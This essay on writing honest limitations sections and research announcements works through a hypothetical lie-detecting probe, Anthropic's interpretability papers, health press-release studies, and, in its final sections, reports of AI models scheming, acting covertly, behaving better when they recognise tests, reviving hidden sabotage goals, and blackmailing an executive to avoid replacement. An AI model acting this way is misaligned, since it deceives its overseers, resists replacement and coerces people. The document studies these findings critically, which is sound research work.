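Reviewers find limitations that authors leave out. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) used a language model to extract the limitations in 2,700 NeurIPS papers from 2022 and 2023 and the criticisms in their public reviews. The papers contained six or seven limitations each, and the reviews added another ten to twelve. Reviewers can be petty or wrong, so some of these criticisms may not be real flaws. Still, a required limitations section does not cover everything an informed critic would want to know. None of these studies measured whether the sections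 helped readers.

### Confession, dismissal and reflection

*The art of limitations* (Lingard, 2015), an article for medical researchers, describes three common ways of writing a limitations section. In a hypothetical study that can illustrate them, a team trains a linear probe to detect when a language model is lying. In the training data, the researchers told the model when to lie and when to be truthful, and the probe correctly classifies 96% of new answers of the same kind.

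Some limitations are written as apologies: "Owing to limited time and computing resources, we could study only lies that we had instructed the model to tell." Readers learn why the team studied only instructed lies, but not what difference that makes to the findings.

A dismissal mentions a problem and then treats it as unimportant: "Although we studied only instructed lies, the probe detects deception itself, so we expect it to work equally well in deployment." The second half assumes what a sceptical reader would question.

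Reflecting on a limitation means working out its consequences, as in this passage: "A model that lies without instruction may show different internal activity. On 400 answers from tasks where this happened, accuracy was 68%. A clean result from the probe is therefore weak evidence that a deployed model is honest."

Lingard thinks only the third manner serves the purpose of a limitations section. But authors may play down a limitation if they have a good reason. *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* (Puhan, Akl and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of elderly people whose authors considered whether wealthier patients were more likely to take part. They judged this unlikely because access to health care, and so to the study, did not depend on wealth, an argument readers can check.

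In *Limited by our limitations*, Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019) recommend that authors describe each limitation, explain its implications, give possible alternative approaches and say what they did to reduce its harm. Smith and colleagues based early versions of their worksheet's questions on this advice.

### Finding the decisive caveat

A team that has listed its limitations still has to decide which one matters most. It can do so in four steps:

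1. List the choices that could have changed the result, including the choice of data, model, settings, measure and comparison.
2. Rank them by their likely effect on the main claim.
3. Measure the effect of those near the top, and rank again if the numbers are surprising.
4. Put any decisive caveat in the abstract, beside the claim it limits.

For the lie detector, the result might look like this:

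| Choice | Check | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies only | 400 answers from tasks where the model sometimes lied unprompted | 68% |
| English only | 500 test questions translated into Spanish | 91% |
| Probe reads layer 16 | Same test at layers 12 and 20 | 94% and 95% |
| One model | None | Unknown |

The ranking depends on what the paper claims. If it claims to detect lying, the first row is decisive, because the main use for a lie detector is to catch lies that nobody requested. If it claims only that lies told on instruction leave a trace in the model's activity, the first row matters much less. The last row could be as serious as the first, so the team should not rank it low just because it has no number.

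Sample size belongs with the percentage. For a proportion p measured on n independent answers, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 68% of 400 answers correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 73%, so sampling error does not explain the drop from 96%. If the team had tested only 20 answers and got 14 right, the interval would run from about 50% to 90%. That result could hardly rule out guessing, which would score 50% because half of the 400 answers are lies.

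Puhan and colleagues ask for both the direction and the size of any bias. Authors who cannot measure the size can often still give the direction. For instance, if the researchers wrote the test questions, they may have made the lies unusually blatant, in which case 96% is more likely to be too high than too low. Readers learn far more from that explanation than from "our questions may be biased".

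Puhan and colleagues also suggest ending the results in the abstract with a sentence on the one or two main limitations, and writing a conclusion that reflects how serious they are. Few authors have done this. In a 2007 study described by Al Azher and colleagues, John Ioannidis found that only 17% of articles in top journals mentioned limitations in the main text, and about 1% did so in the abstract or a dedicated section. The study predates the recent conference rules, but those rules mostly produced sections at the end of papers rather than statements in the abstract.

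### Examples, failed attempts and baselines

Readers of interpretability papers see a handful of striking examples and have to guess how typical they are. Admitting that an example is cherry-picked, as Templeton and colleagues did, helps a little, but explaining how the examples were chosen is more useful, as in "We read 60 transcripts and show the three clearest" or "These are the first five in the test set, in order." Showing the clearest examples is a reasonable way to explain an idea, as long as the paper also includes some random ones.

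Failed attempts matter because a success found after many tries is weaker evidence than a success at the first try. Suppose a team tries 20 steering vectors that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Readers can't see this if a paper reports only the "successful" vector and leaves out that the other 19 failed. Reporting failures also saves other researchers time. One participant in the REAL ML study often wished that papers disclosed failed experiments, to know what not to try. Lipton and Steinhardt also recommend error analysis, which means studying the cases a method gets wrong. For the lie detector, it might show that most of the lies the probe misses are lies of omission, and users could then plan around them.

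A comparison with a baseline is informative only if authors report it for the difficult cases as well as the easy ones. Suppose the team also has a second language model read the conversations, without access to internal activity, and judge which answers are lies. It scores 94% on instructed lies, slightly below the probe, but 75% on unprompted ones, above the probe's 68%. "Our probe outperforms a language-model baseline" would then be true only for instructed lies, though the unprompted ones matter more. The team should also say how much effort it put into the baseline, since weak baselines at first misled even Kantamneni and colleagues.

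### A caveat with a denominator

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps a model takes from a prompt to its next word. To draw one, researchers train a more interpretable "replacement model" to imitate parts of the original, then trace how its features influence one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a series of case studies, including one of two-step reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

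"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" states in its introduction, before the first case study, that its attribution graphs give "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". It adds that its examples are success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The caveat is useful and well placed, because someone who read one success after another might otherwise assume that the method usually works.

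It could still be more exact. Lindsey and colleagues admit that the share is difficult to quantify, and they don't give the number of prompts or define "satisfying". The prompts were also ones the team had decided to try, so nobody can infer a success rate for ordinary conversations. A stronger version would read: "We drew 200 prompts at random from this dataset, and two researchers independently judged that the graph explained the answer in 50 of them." (The numbers here are invented.)

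Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude seemed to choose a rhyming word before starting a line of poetry, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the replacement model may lack the relevant features or that Claude may not always plan. This caveat changes the claim from "Claude plans its rhymes" to "Claude sometimes plans its rhymes", but it appears in a side note. Anthropic's blog post on the two papers includes neither this figure nor the earlier one of a quarter. It states in general terms that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, and that people need a few hours to understand the result even for short prompts.

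The caveat most relevant to safety comes in the discussion, where Lindsey and colleagues caution against exaggerating how ready the method is for auditing models, because it would very likely miss important computations. An auditor who used it and found nothing wrong should be only a little less suspicious of the model. Users can act on this caveat because it addresses the mistake they are most likely to make.

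*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, is more exact about where the technique fails. It warns that the graphs do not explain how a model decides which earlier words to attend to, and that this makes many of them "essentially useless". In one example, Claude correctly picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature for whatever follows "(b)", but does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In another, Claude refuses a request for malware disguised with erratic capital letters. Almost everything in the graph for the disguised words is unexplained error, so researchers cannot trace where the refusal came from. Readers can tell from these examples that the tool is a poor fit for studying multiple-choice tests or disguised requests.

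Ameisen and colleagues also explain how they chose the test prompts behind one of their main figures. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. They kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which removes the easy cases. They also report comparisons in which their method barely wins, which a team intent on promotion could have left out. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, it beats a simpler design by 0.61 to 0.37 on a score that rewards complete explanations, but by only 0.80 to 0.78 on a score that gives partial credit.

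### One abstract, written twice

The team with the lie detector might first write:

> As language models grow more capable, detecting deception becomes essential. We introduce a lightweight probe that identifies lies from a model's internal activity. It achieves 96% accuracy and outperforms a language-model baseline. Our results show that internal monitoring is a practical safeguard against deceptive AI.

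The third sentence is accurate for instructed lies, and the final sentence depends on a test that the abstract omits. A revised version could read:

> We trained a linear probe to detect lies from the internal activity of one 8-billion-parameter language model. When we told the model whether to lie, the probe classified 96% of 1,000 new answers correctly. On 400 answers from tasks where the model sometimes lied unprompted, it classified 68% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A second language model that read only the conversations scored 94% and 75% on the same two sets of answers. The probe takes far less compute to run and may be useful as a first filter, but it would miss many unprompted lies.

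The revision keeps the 96%, which is a real result, and adds the low running cost, a benefit the first version left out. It gives the figure for unprompted lies right after the one for instructed lies, so a journalist who copies the headline number will at least have seen the other. The Spanish test and the comparison of layers can stay in the limitations section, since neither would change what most readers do.

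The second abstract is nearly twice as long, and some authors will worry that it makes the work look less important. It may, but leaving unprompted lies out of the abstract would not make the probe any better at catching them, and anyone who built a monitoring system based on the first version would discover the limitation later, with worse consequences.

### Lists that hide the important item

Authors can also hide a decisive caveat among harmless ones. The team might write: "We tested one model. Our prompts are mostly in English. Probes can be sensitive to their training data. Accuracy was lower on unprompted lies. Larger models may behave differently." All of these sentences are true, but the fourth undermines the paper's main claim, and nothing signals that it matters more than the others.

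Ross and Bibler Zaidi complain that authors too often describe limitations in generic terms and waste words on irrelevant ones. Authors can spot a generic limitation by asking whether the sentence would fit equally well in another team's paper. "Probes can be sensitive to their training data" would, so authors should either report how sensitive their probe was or cut the sentence. They can put the decisive caveat first, with its number, and move minor ones to an appendix. Smith and colleagues suggest that authors short of space could publish their completed worksheet there.

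Limitations sections seem to resemble one another across the field. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 research areas on 40 types of limitation and found that about 97% of the combinations did not differ significantly from the average. That figure exaggerates the uniformity, because many combinations are rare and the statistical test was strict, so the study could easily have missed real differences.

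Warnings without evidence can also do harm. One participant in the REAL ML study objected to speculative limitations, comparing them to untested health advice given to pregnant women for decades. Smith and colleagues advise authors to begin with what they know and to label any speculation. Authors can report "We did not test other languages" as a fact about their study, but they would need separate evidence to claim that "the probe will fail in other languages."

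### Claiming too little

Researchers who dislike hype may overcorrect. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that researchers in language technology often imply that the best systems are less capable than they are. Unlike overclaiming, which usually concerns an author's own method, this kind of underclaiming often concerns other people's methods.

One cause is reliance on old evidence. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could make leading systems fail at reading comprehension. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69 on the same two tests. Yet papers kept citing the 2017 result, sometimes as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference.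 None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which came out in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with a nearly identical design scored 96%.

Another cause is test sets built from questions a particular model gets wrong. Anyone can assemble such a set for any model that makes mistakes, and the model will score zero on it. The score is almost useless as a measure of the model's general ability, although papers cite such scores as if they measured it.

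Bowman gives two reasons why understating models' abilities can harm safety. First, researchers can lose credibility. A company that uses a model to screen job applications can see that it does what the company wants. If researchers insist that such models understand nothing, the company has little reason to believe them when they add, correctly, that the model is biased. Second, governments and researchers cannot plan for the effects of highly capable systems if they keep reading that present systems barely work, and they may dismiss serious risks as remote.

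Bowman relies on chosen examples and does not measure how common underclaiming is or show that a company ignored a warning because of it. Bowman also accepts that hype remains a problem, probably worst in company publicity and the press. But the argument about preparation has held up, since language models have improved enormously since 2021 and anyone who relied on studies of BERT would have been badly surprised.

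Bowman proposes that authors who report a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. Bowman deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes. Developers try to keep successes and remove failures in the next generation of models, so a reported failure goes out of date sooner than a reported success.

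Safety researchers should not always claim less when in doubt, because whether understatement is cautious depends on the subject. Understating how well a lie detector works may lead developers to neglect a useful tool, but it won't make anyone trust the detector too much, whereas developers who read an understated account of a model's ability to deceive people may release it with too few safeguards. A finding such as "The probe missed a third of unprompted lies" may reflect a weak probe or a model that is good at hiding its lies, and researchers who know which should say so.

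## Announcing results to the public

Most people who hear about a study never open the paper, so a careful abstract helps them only if the announcement includes the same caveats. At a university, researchers and a press officer usually draft a press release together. A journalist then writes a story, and a sub-editor, one step further from the research, adds the headline. At an AI company, researchers write the paper, but outsiders often can't tell who wrote the announcement. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 post on the "J-space" names no author.

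A caveat can disappear at any of these steps. Health research provides the best measurements of how often this happens and of the downsides of preventing it.

### Exaggeration in university press releases

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases on health-related studies, issued in 2011 by 20 leading British universities. It compared each release with the journal article behind it and with the news coverage, which came to 668 stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the article. For instance, an article might report that wine drinkers have higher cancer rates, while the release claims that wine increases the risk of cancer.

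They looked for exaggerated advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people based on animals or cells.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, if the release did | News stories that exaggerated, if the release did not | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
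| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For causal claims, the odds of an exaggerated story were 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, after an exaggerated release and 0.18/0.82, or about 0.2, after any other release. The first figure is roughly 20 times the second. The intervals are wide, especially for conclusions about people, but even their lower bounds show a strong association.

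Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but much less than critics often assume. University of Michigan's *Journalists tend to temper, not exaggerate, scientific claims, U-M study shows* reports a compatible result from a different method. The researchers trained a computer model to rate how certain a claim sounds, though human readers often disagree about such ratings.

The British study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. Some articles may be easy for both press officers and journalists to misread. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so a causal link is likely.

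Scientists share the blame with press officers for exaggerated press releases. Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to the scientists and note that universities rarely issue a release without their approval. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated.

Exaggeration may not have gained the press releases much extra coverage. Releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. The gap was also about seven percentage points for the other two types of exaggeration. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the upper limits of their confidence intervals were 21 to 27 points, so exaggeration could still have a worthwhile benefit.

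A follow-up, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, added press releases from journals and found that only 14% of releases making causal statements about correlations had a suitable caveat. Of the releases with a caveat, 63% received news coverage, compared with 47% of those without one. This doesn't show that caveats increase coverage, because press officers may have felt safe adding them to stories that were already certain to attract interest.

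### A trial of more careful releases

An experiment can separate the effect of wording from the appeal of the story. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) worked with nine British press offices, which sent them 312 releases shortly before publication. The team randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement about cause, such as a warning that an observational study could not show that wine caused cancer. The third group received both suggestions, and the fourth received only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could reject any suggestion.

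The team then examined 2,257 news items. They first compared the groups as randomised, whether or not press offices followed the suggestions. They also compared releases by their final content. Randomisation does not protect this second comparison, because the press offices that chose careful wording may have differed in other ways.

| Outcome | As randomised: with suggestion / without | By final content: with careful wording / without |
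|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main news claims that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| News items with a statement about cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |
| Releases that got coverage (statement about cause) | 53% / 56% | 66% / 52% |

In the randomised comparison, only the small improvement in headlines was statistically significant. The trial was poor at detecting effects because press offices were already becoming more careful. Even without a suggestion, 82% of main claims in the final releases matched the evidence, compared with 91% when a suggestion was made. The large differences in the last column are plausible but less certain.

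Matching headlines and claims to the evidence had no detectable effect on coverage. For causal claims, the randomised results are consistent with anything from a modest loss of coverage to almost no change. Adams and colleagues reasonably conclude that caution is unlikely to deter journalists.

The third row of the table matters most to anyone writing an announcement. Journalists almost never added a caveat about cause when the release had none, and about 80% of the coverage left it out even when the release had one. By contrast, two-thirds of stories kept the strength of a well-matched main claim. Authors should therefore state the limit in the main claim rather than in a separate sentence that an editor can cut.

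### Whether caveats bore readers

Many writers leave caveats out because they expect readers to lose interest. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. In the first, 164 people recruited online each read nine short science stories. Some ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, some also gave a specific reason, and some had no caveat. About half the participants rated the researchers' confidence from 0 to 100, and the others rated how interesting each story was.

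A general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points and a specific one by about 19. These effects, 0.90 and 1.18 standard deviations, are large for psychology. Interest changed by less than half a point. In a later experiment, the choice of topic changed interest by 10 points, while adding a caveat made almost no difference.

In the second experiment, the team wrote nonsense caveats, which began with words such as "one limitation" but continued with irrelevant facts about the brain. These also lowered perceived confidence, by about 6 points. Bott and colleagues take this as a reason to include caveats that many readers won't understand. But the result is also troubling, because it means a company could appear cautious by admitting to something harmless.

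In the last experiment, 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases deserved a story. Caveats had no detectable effect on their choices. The students sometimes mentioned caveats when explaining what they chose, but far less often than novelty or audience size. Experienced editors might choose differently.

These experiments leave out the common case of a reader who stops before reaching the caveat, as someone scrolling through a feed may do. In the first two, the caveat came last, but participants clicked through every screen, and the team discarded answers from people who failed a memory question. Bott and colleagues also did not test whether readers remember a caveat a week later or act on it.

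Researchers may benefit from stating caveats themselves. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, summarises a 2022 study by Ratcliff and Wicke in which audiences saw researchers who disclosed the uncertainty of their own work as more objective.

### From universities to AI companies

AI companies differ from university press offices, but not every difference makes the health findings less relevant. Universities need journalists to reach the public, so they have some reason to fear that a cautious release will go unreported. A leading AI company has a large audience of its own, and reporters cover its papers within hours, so it risks less by being cautious. A small non-profit with few followers is more like a university in this respect.

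People share social media posts about scientific findings less often when the posts express more uncertainty. A cautious thread may therefore reach fewer readers, even if a cautious press release gets as much newspaper coverage as any other.

Sumner and colleagues compared each press release with a peer-reviewed article. Many AI papers appear without peer review, so a post announcing one can match the paper exactly and still overstate the results.

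The biggest difference is the type of exaggeration. The health researchers studied claims that a change of verb could fix, such as "causes" where "is linked to" would be accurate. Announcements about language models often rely on words borrowed from human psychology, such as "thoughts" and "mind". Adding a hedge does little to correct these, because "Claude may have a mind" is still a strong claim.

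### What Anthropic measured in July 2026

The paper on the J-space by Gurnee and colleagues shows how this problem arises. It starts from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the rest of the brain.

To look for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team developed the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation would tend to make the model say. They made the estimate from

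J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the activation at one layer and position in the text, and h_final is the activation in the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative shows how a tiny change in h would alter h_final. The team averaged it over 1,000 prompts, to separate a general disposition to say a word from its use in one particular text. They could then score every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary:

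scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here W is the model's table for turning final activations into words, "norm" rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The J-space is the activity that a few of these word directions can account for.

The team then tested the effect of changing the J-space. Claude normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the team replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", it answered "6". A single swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude said a Spanish passage was in French, but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked to.

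They also removed the most active J-space patterns. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. According to Anthropic, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

These interventions show that changing the patterns changes what Claude reports and how it reasons. It is much harder to show that the patterns form a workspace like the brain's, and the experiments do not test whether Claude has experiences.

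### How the company presented it

Anthropic's post begins by describing the reader's brain and the thoughts "consciously accessible" to it, then reports a similar distinction in Claude. By the third paragraph, the post describes an active pattern as meaning that Claude has a word "on its mind". The disclaimer about consciousness comes only in the sixth paragraph, after a list of five findings.

Other caveats moved further back in the post. Gurnee and colleagues say in their introduction that they do not claim language models reproduce the full architecture of the theory. They explain that the brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate in loops, whereas Claude's works within a single pass through the network. They also warn there that the lens captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely. The post describes the differences from the brain near the end, and first mentions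 that the lens is imperfect after three examples of how it can expose misbehaviour.

The post is more careful than the paper on one point. In a staged test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an executive but never did. When the team suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes did. Gurnee and colleagues write in their introduction that such changes can reveal "malicious propensities that were otherwise concealed". In the post, the company says only that Claude's good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by knowing it was in a test.

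Shorter texts left out the caveats. A notice about the Anthropic research on the website of Unicog, the French laboratory where the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene works, mentioned a "strikingly similar divide inside Claude". The notice included no caveats, although it linked to a commentary with several.

Not all journalists made matters worse. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) stated in its second paragraph that the company had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything, earlier than Anthropic's own post did. A week later, however, *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, joked that "this time the headlines say they found consciousness!"

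### What the invited experts wrote

Anthropic published three outside commentaries with the paper. In the first, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the paper, so they know it very well but also have a stake in its success.

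They listed important differences between humans and Claude. In humans, information enters the workspace abruptly, in an all-or-nothing process called ignition. They thought the team had not yet fully demonstrated this in Claude. Claude also lacks a body, lasting memory of events, and brain activity that continues without input. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, while human working memory holds three or four items. Later analysis, however, suggested that many of the 25 belonged to the same few ideas.

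The second commentary, by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, divides the paper's main claim into three. The weakest is that some of Claude's internal representations are available for report and reasoning, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream. They consider this unproven, partly because the lens is designed to find influential directions, so it is less surprising that those directions have wide influence. The strongest claim is that the stream works like the workspace in the theory, coordinating many separate modules. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they have no evidence of clearly separated modules.

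Butlin and colleagues nevertheless accept the term "global workspace". They consider the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has yet produced, but they are still very uncertain whether such models have experiences.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote the third commentary. His team reproduced the core results in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and he was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses to auditors, but also to miss things and raise false alarms. He called the comparison with a global workspace the "least interesting claim", and the paper hardly changed his view on whether models are conscious.

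One objection to the framing is that "conscious access" makes people think of feelings, which the experiments did not measure. Anthropic answers that philosophers use the term functionally, for thoughts that their owner can report, reason with and act on. The company accepts that such access may not imply any experience. Dehaene and Naccache go further, arguing that the supposed mystery of experience will disappear once scientists understand how the brain processes conscious information. On their theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace.

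The experts therefore disagree about what the central term implies. A reader who accepts Dehaene and Naccache's theory could reasonably take the paper as evidence of a degree of consciousness, while someone who thinks consciousness requires living cells could accept every experiment and still reject that conclusion. Few readers of a social media post will know that experts dispute what the term implies. Anthropic could have avoided much of the confusion by opening with "patterns that Claude can report and reason with" and introducing the theory later.

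### A procedure for laboratories

A laboratory should first choose the decisive caveat and put it in the opening paragraphs of its post and the first message of its thread. For the July paper, the first message could have read:

> We changed Claude's answers to questions that need several steps of reasoning by changing a small set of its internal patterns. Our tool finds only some of these patterns, and the results do not show that Claude has experiences.

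This message takes 229 characters, short enough for a standard post on X. Its first sentence describes only what the team did, so it stays accurate if someone copies it without the second. The message will probably reach a smaller audience, since fewer people may share it. The laboratory also has to leave out other caveats, and its researchers may disagree about which one matters most.

The post should then state plainly what the team did not show. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* criticises stock phrases such as "this research has not been peer reviewed", which do not explain what is uncertain about the science. "We did not test how often the lens misses a harmful plan" would be more useful to someone who wants to monitor a model, if it is true of the study. Such statements can backfire, because a company that denies having found consciousness makes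 readers think about consciousness. If the rest of the announcement does not compare the findings to consciousness, the denial may be unnecessary.

Outside comments are most valuable when they arrive early enough to change the research. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts with Anthropic's team more than a month before publication, and their questions led to new experiments. In one, the team gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. When the team removed the "France" pattern from the earlier layers of the workspace, Claude could still name France but was about five times as likely to fail when told to avoid it.

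This process takes weeks, and confidential drafts may leak. The company also chooses the commentators, and all three commentaries on the July paper were broadly favourable. Anthropic named its commentators and linked to their work, but quoted none of their reservations. A company should invite at least one likely critic and quote the strongest reservation in its post.

Authors should approve the publicity, but the British releases show that approval alone achieves little. A stricter rule would require a named author to compare every claim in the post with the paper. For example, Anthropic writes that the J-space "gives us a way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying". An author who checked this against the paper's warning about the lens might change it to "lets us read some of the concepts Claude is using but not mentioning". A colleague who did not work on the study should also read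 the post, because authors, like the company, benefit from a flattering announcement. These checks could take a day or more, often close to a product launch, and the company has to let researchers overrule its communications staff.

Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings* reports that Ben Goldacre, a doctor who writes about bad science, wants journals to treat a press release as part of the scientific publication, hold its authors to account and publish letters about its errors. A company that publishes its own papers has no journal to do this, but it could link to serious criticisms from the original post.

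When an announcement turns out to be wrong, the laboratory should add a dated correction at the top of the post, repeat it in the original thread and send it to journalists who covered the story. If it edits the text silently, people who quoted the old version will not find out. Visible corrections embarrass the laboratory, and competitors or people suing it may use them against it.

Corrections also work less well than getting the first version right. Bott and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and soon afterwards that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked what had caused the fire. Many of the people who saw a popular thread will also never see a correction to it, and neither will anyone who relies on an AI summary of the first version.

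## Claims that a model is safe or dangerous

A university press office is mainly tempted to exaggerate a finding's importance, but an AI company can gain from two opposite kinds of finding. Announcing that its model has become safer reassures customers and lawmakers, while announcing that the model did something frightening may worry them but also advertises how capable it is. In 2025 OpenAI published a reassuring study and Anthropic published an alarming one. Both companies stated their main caveats, yet the most quotable number in each study means less than it seems to.

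### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents a joint study with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. A model schemes if it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers could not observe aims directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

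Researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and require the model to refuse a task and report the problem if it cannot comply. To test whether the training carried over to new situations, the team used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently.

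| Measure | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 32.5-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2-fold |

OpenAI calls the fall in covert actions "a significant win, about a 30× improvement". The last row comes from an internal test on conversations that resemble real use, in which ChatGPT might claim to have fixed some code when it had not. OpenAI warns that the reductions are not directly comparable because this test used a different method, and says it does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller. The summary near the top of the post omits the chat result, although someone who uses ChatGPT at work has more reason to care about the 14.2% than about the 0.4%.

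OpenAI also calls covert actions "a proxy for scheming" in the summary, but later reports that o3's "scheming propensity" fell from 13% to 0.4%, as if the team had measured scheming itself.

### If the models recognised the tests

The summary states the most important caveat right after the numbers. Models may behave better because they recognise that they are being tested, and the trained models recognised tests more often. The team had good evidence that this affects behaviour. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks.

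A simple calculation shows how much this could change the result. Suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, that it recognised a share b of the tests before training, and that it recognised a share a afterwards. All the covert actions then come from the remaining tests, and the reduction in those is

(13 / 0.4) × (1 − a) / (1 − b) = 32.5 × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

If b was 20%, o3 originally acted covertly in 16.25% of the tests it did not recognise. The table shows what would follow for different values of a. (These shares are invented.)

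| Tests recognised after training | Covert actions in the other tests | Reduction from 16.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 32.5-fold |
| 60% | 1% | 16-fold |
| 90% | 4% | 4-fold |
| 95% | 8% | 2-fold |
| 97.5% | 16% | Almost none |

On these assumptions, test recognition could explain the whole fall only if o3 recognised nearly every test. That seems unlikely across so many different environments, so the training probably did some good. But a 30-fold reduction measured in tests could easily be a fourfold reduction when the model thinks its actions are real. Nobody can read the correct value of a directly from the transcripts, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

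Training can also teach a model to hide its scheming better, and OpenAI acknowledges that this would look the same from outside as removing it. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that trained models sometimes quoted the rules correctly and acted covertly anyway, or misquoted them to justify doing so. The researchers also gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor. Anti-scheming training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back.

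The two partners gave very different impressions of the same research, though both of their statements can be true. OpenAI wrote that models in use had little opportunity to scheme in ways that could cause significant harm. Two days later, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, recorded an interview with Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary, Hobbhahn argued that models are "already scheming in limited but concerning ways".

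### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, released in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model works for a fictional company and can read the staff's emails. It learns that the company is about to replace it, and that the person behind the decision is having an affair. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

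Nolan gives 79% as the lowest rate, but this holds only for the models named in the article. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* reports much lower rates in adapted versions of the test: 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini.

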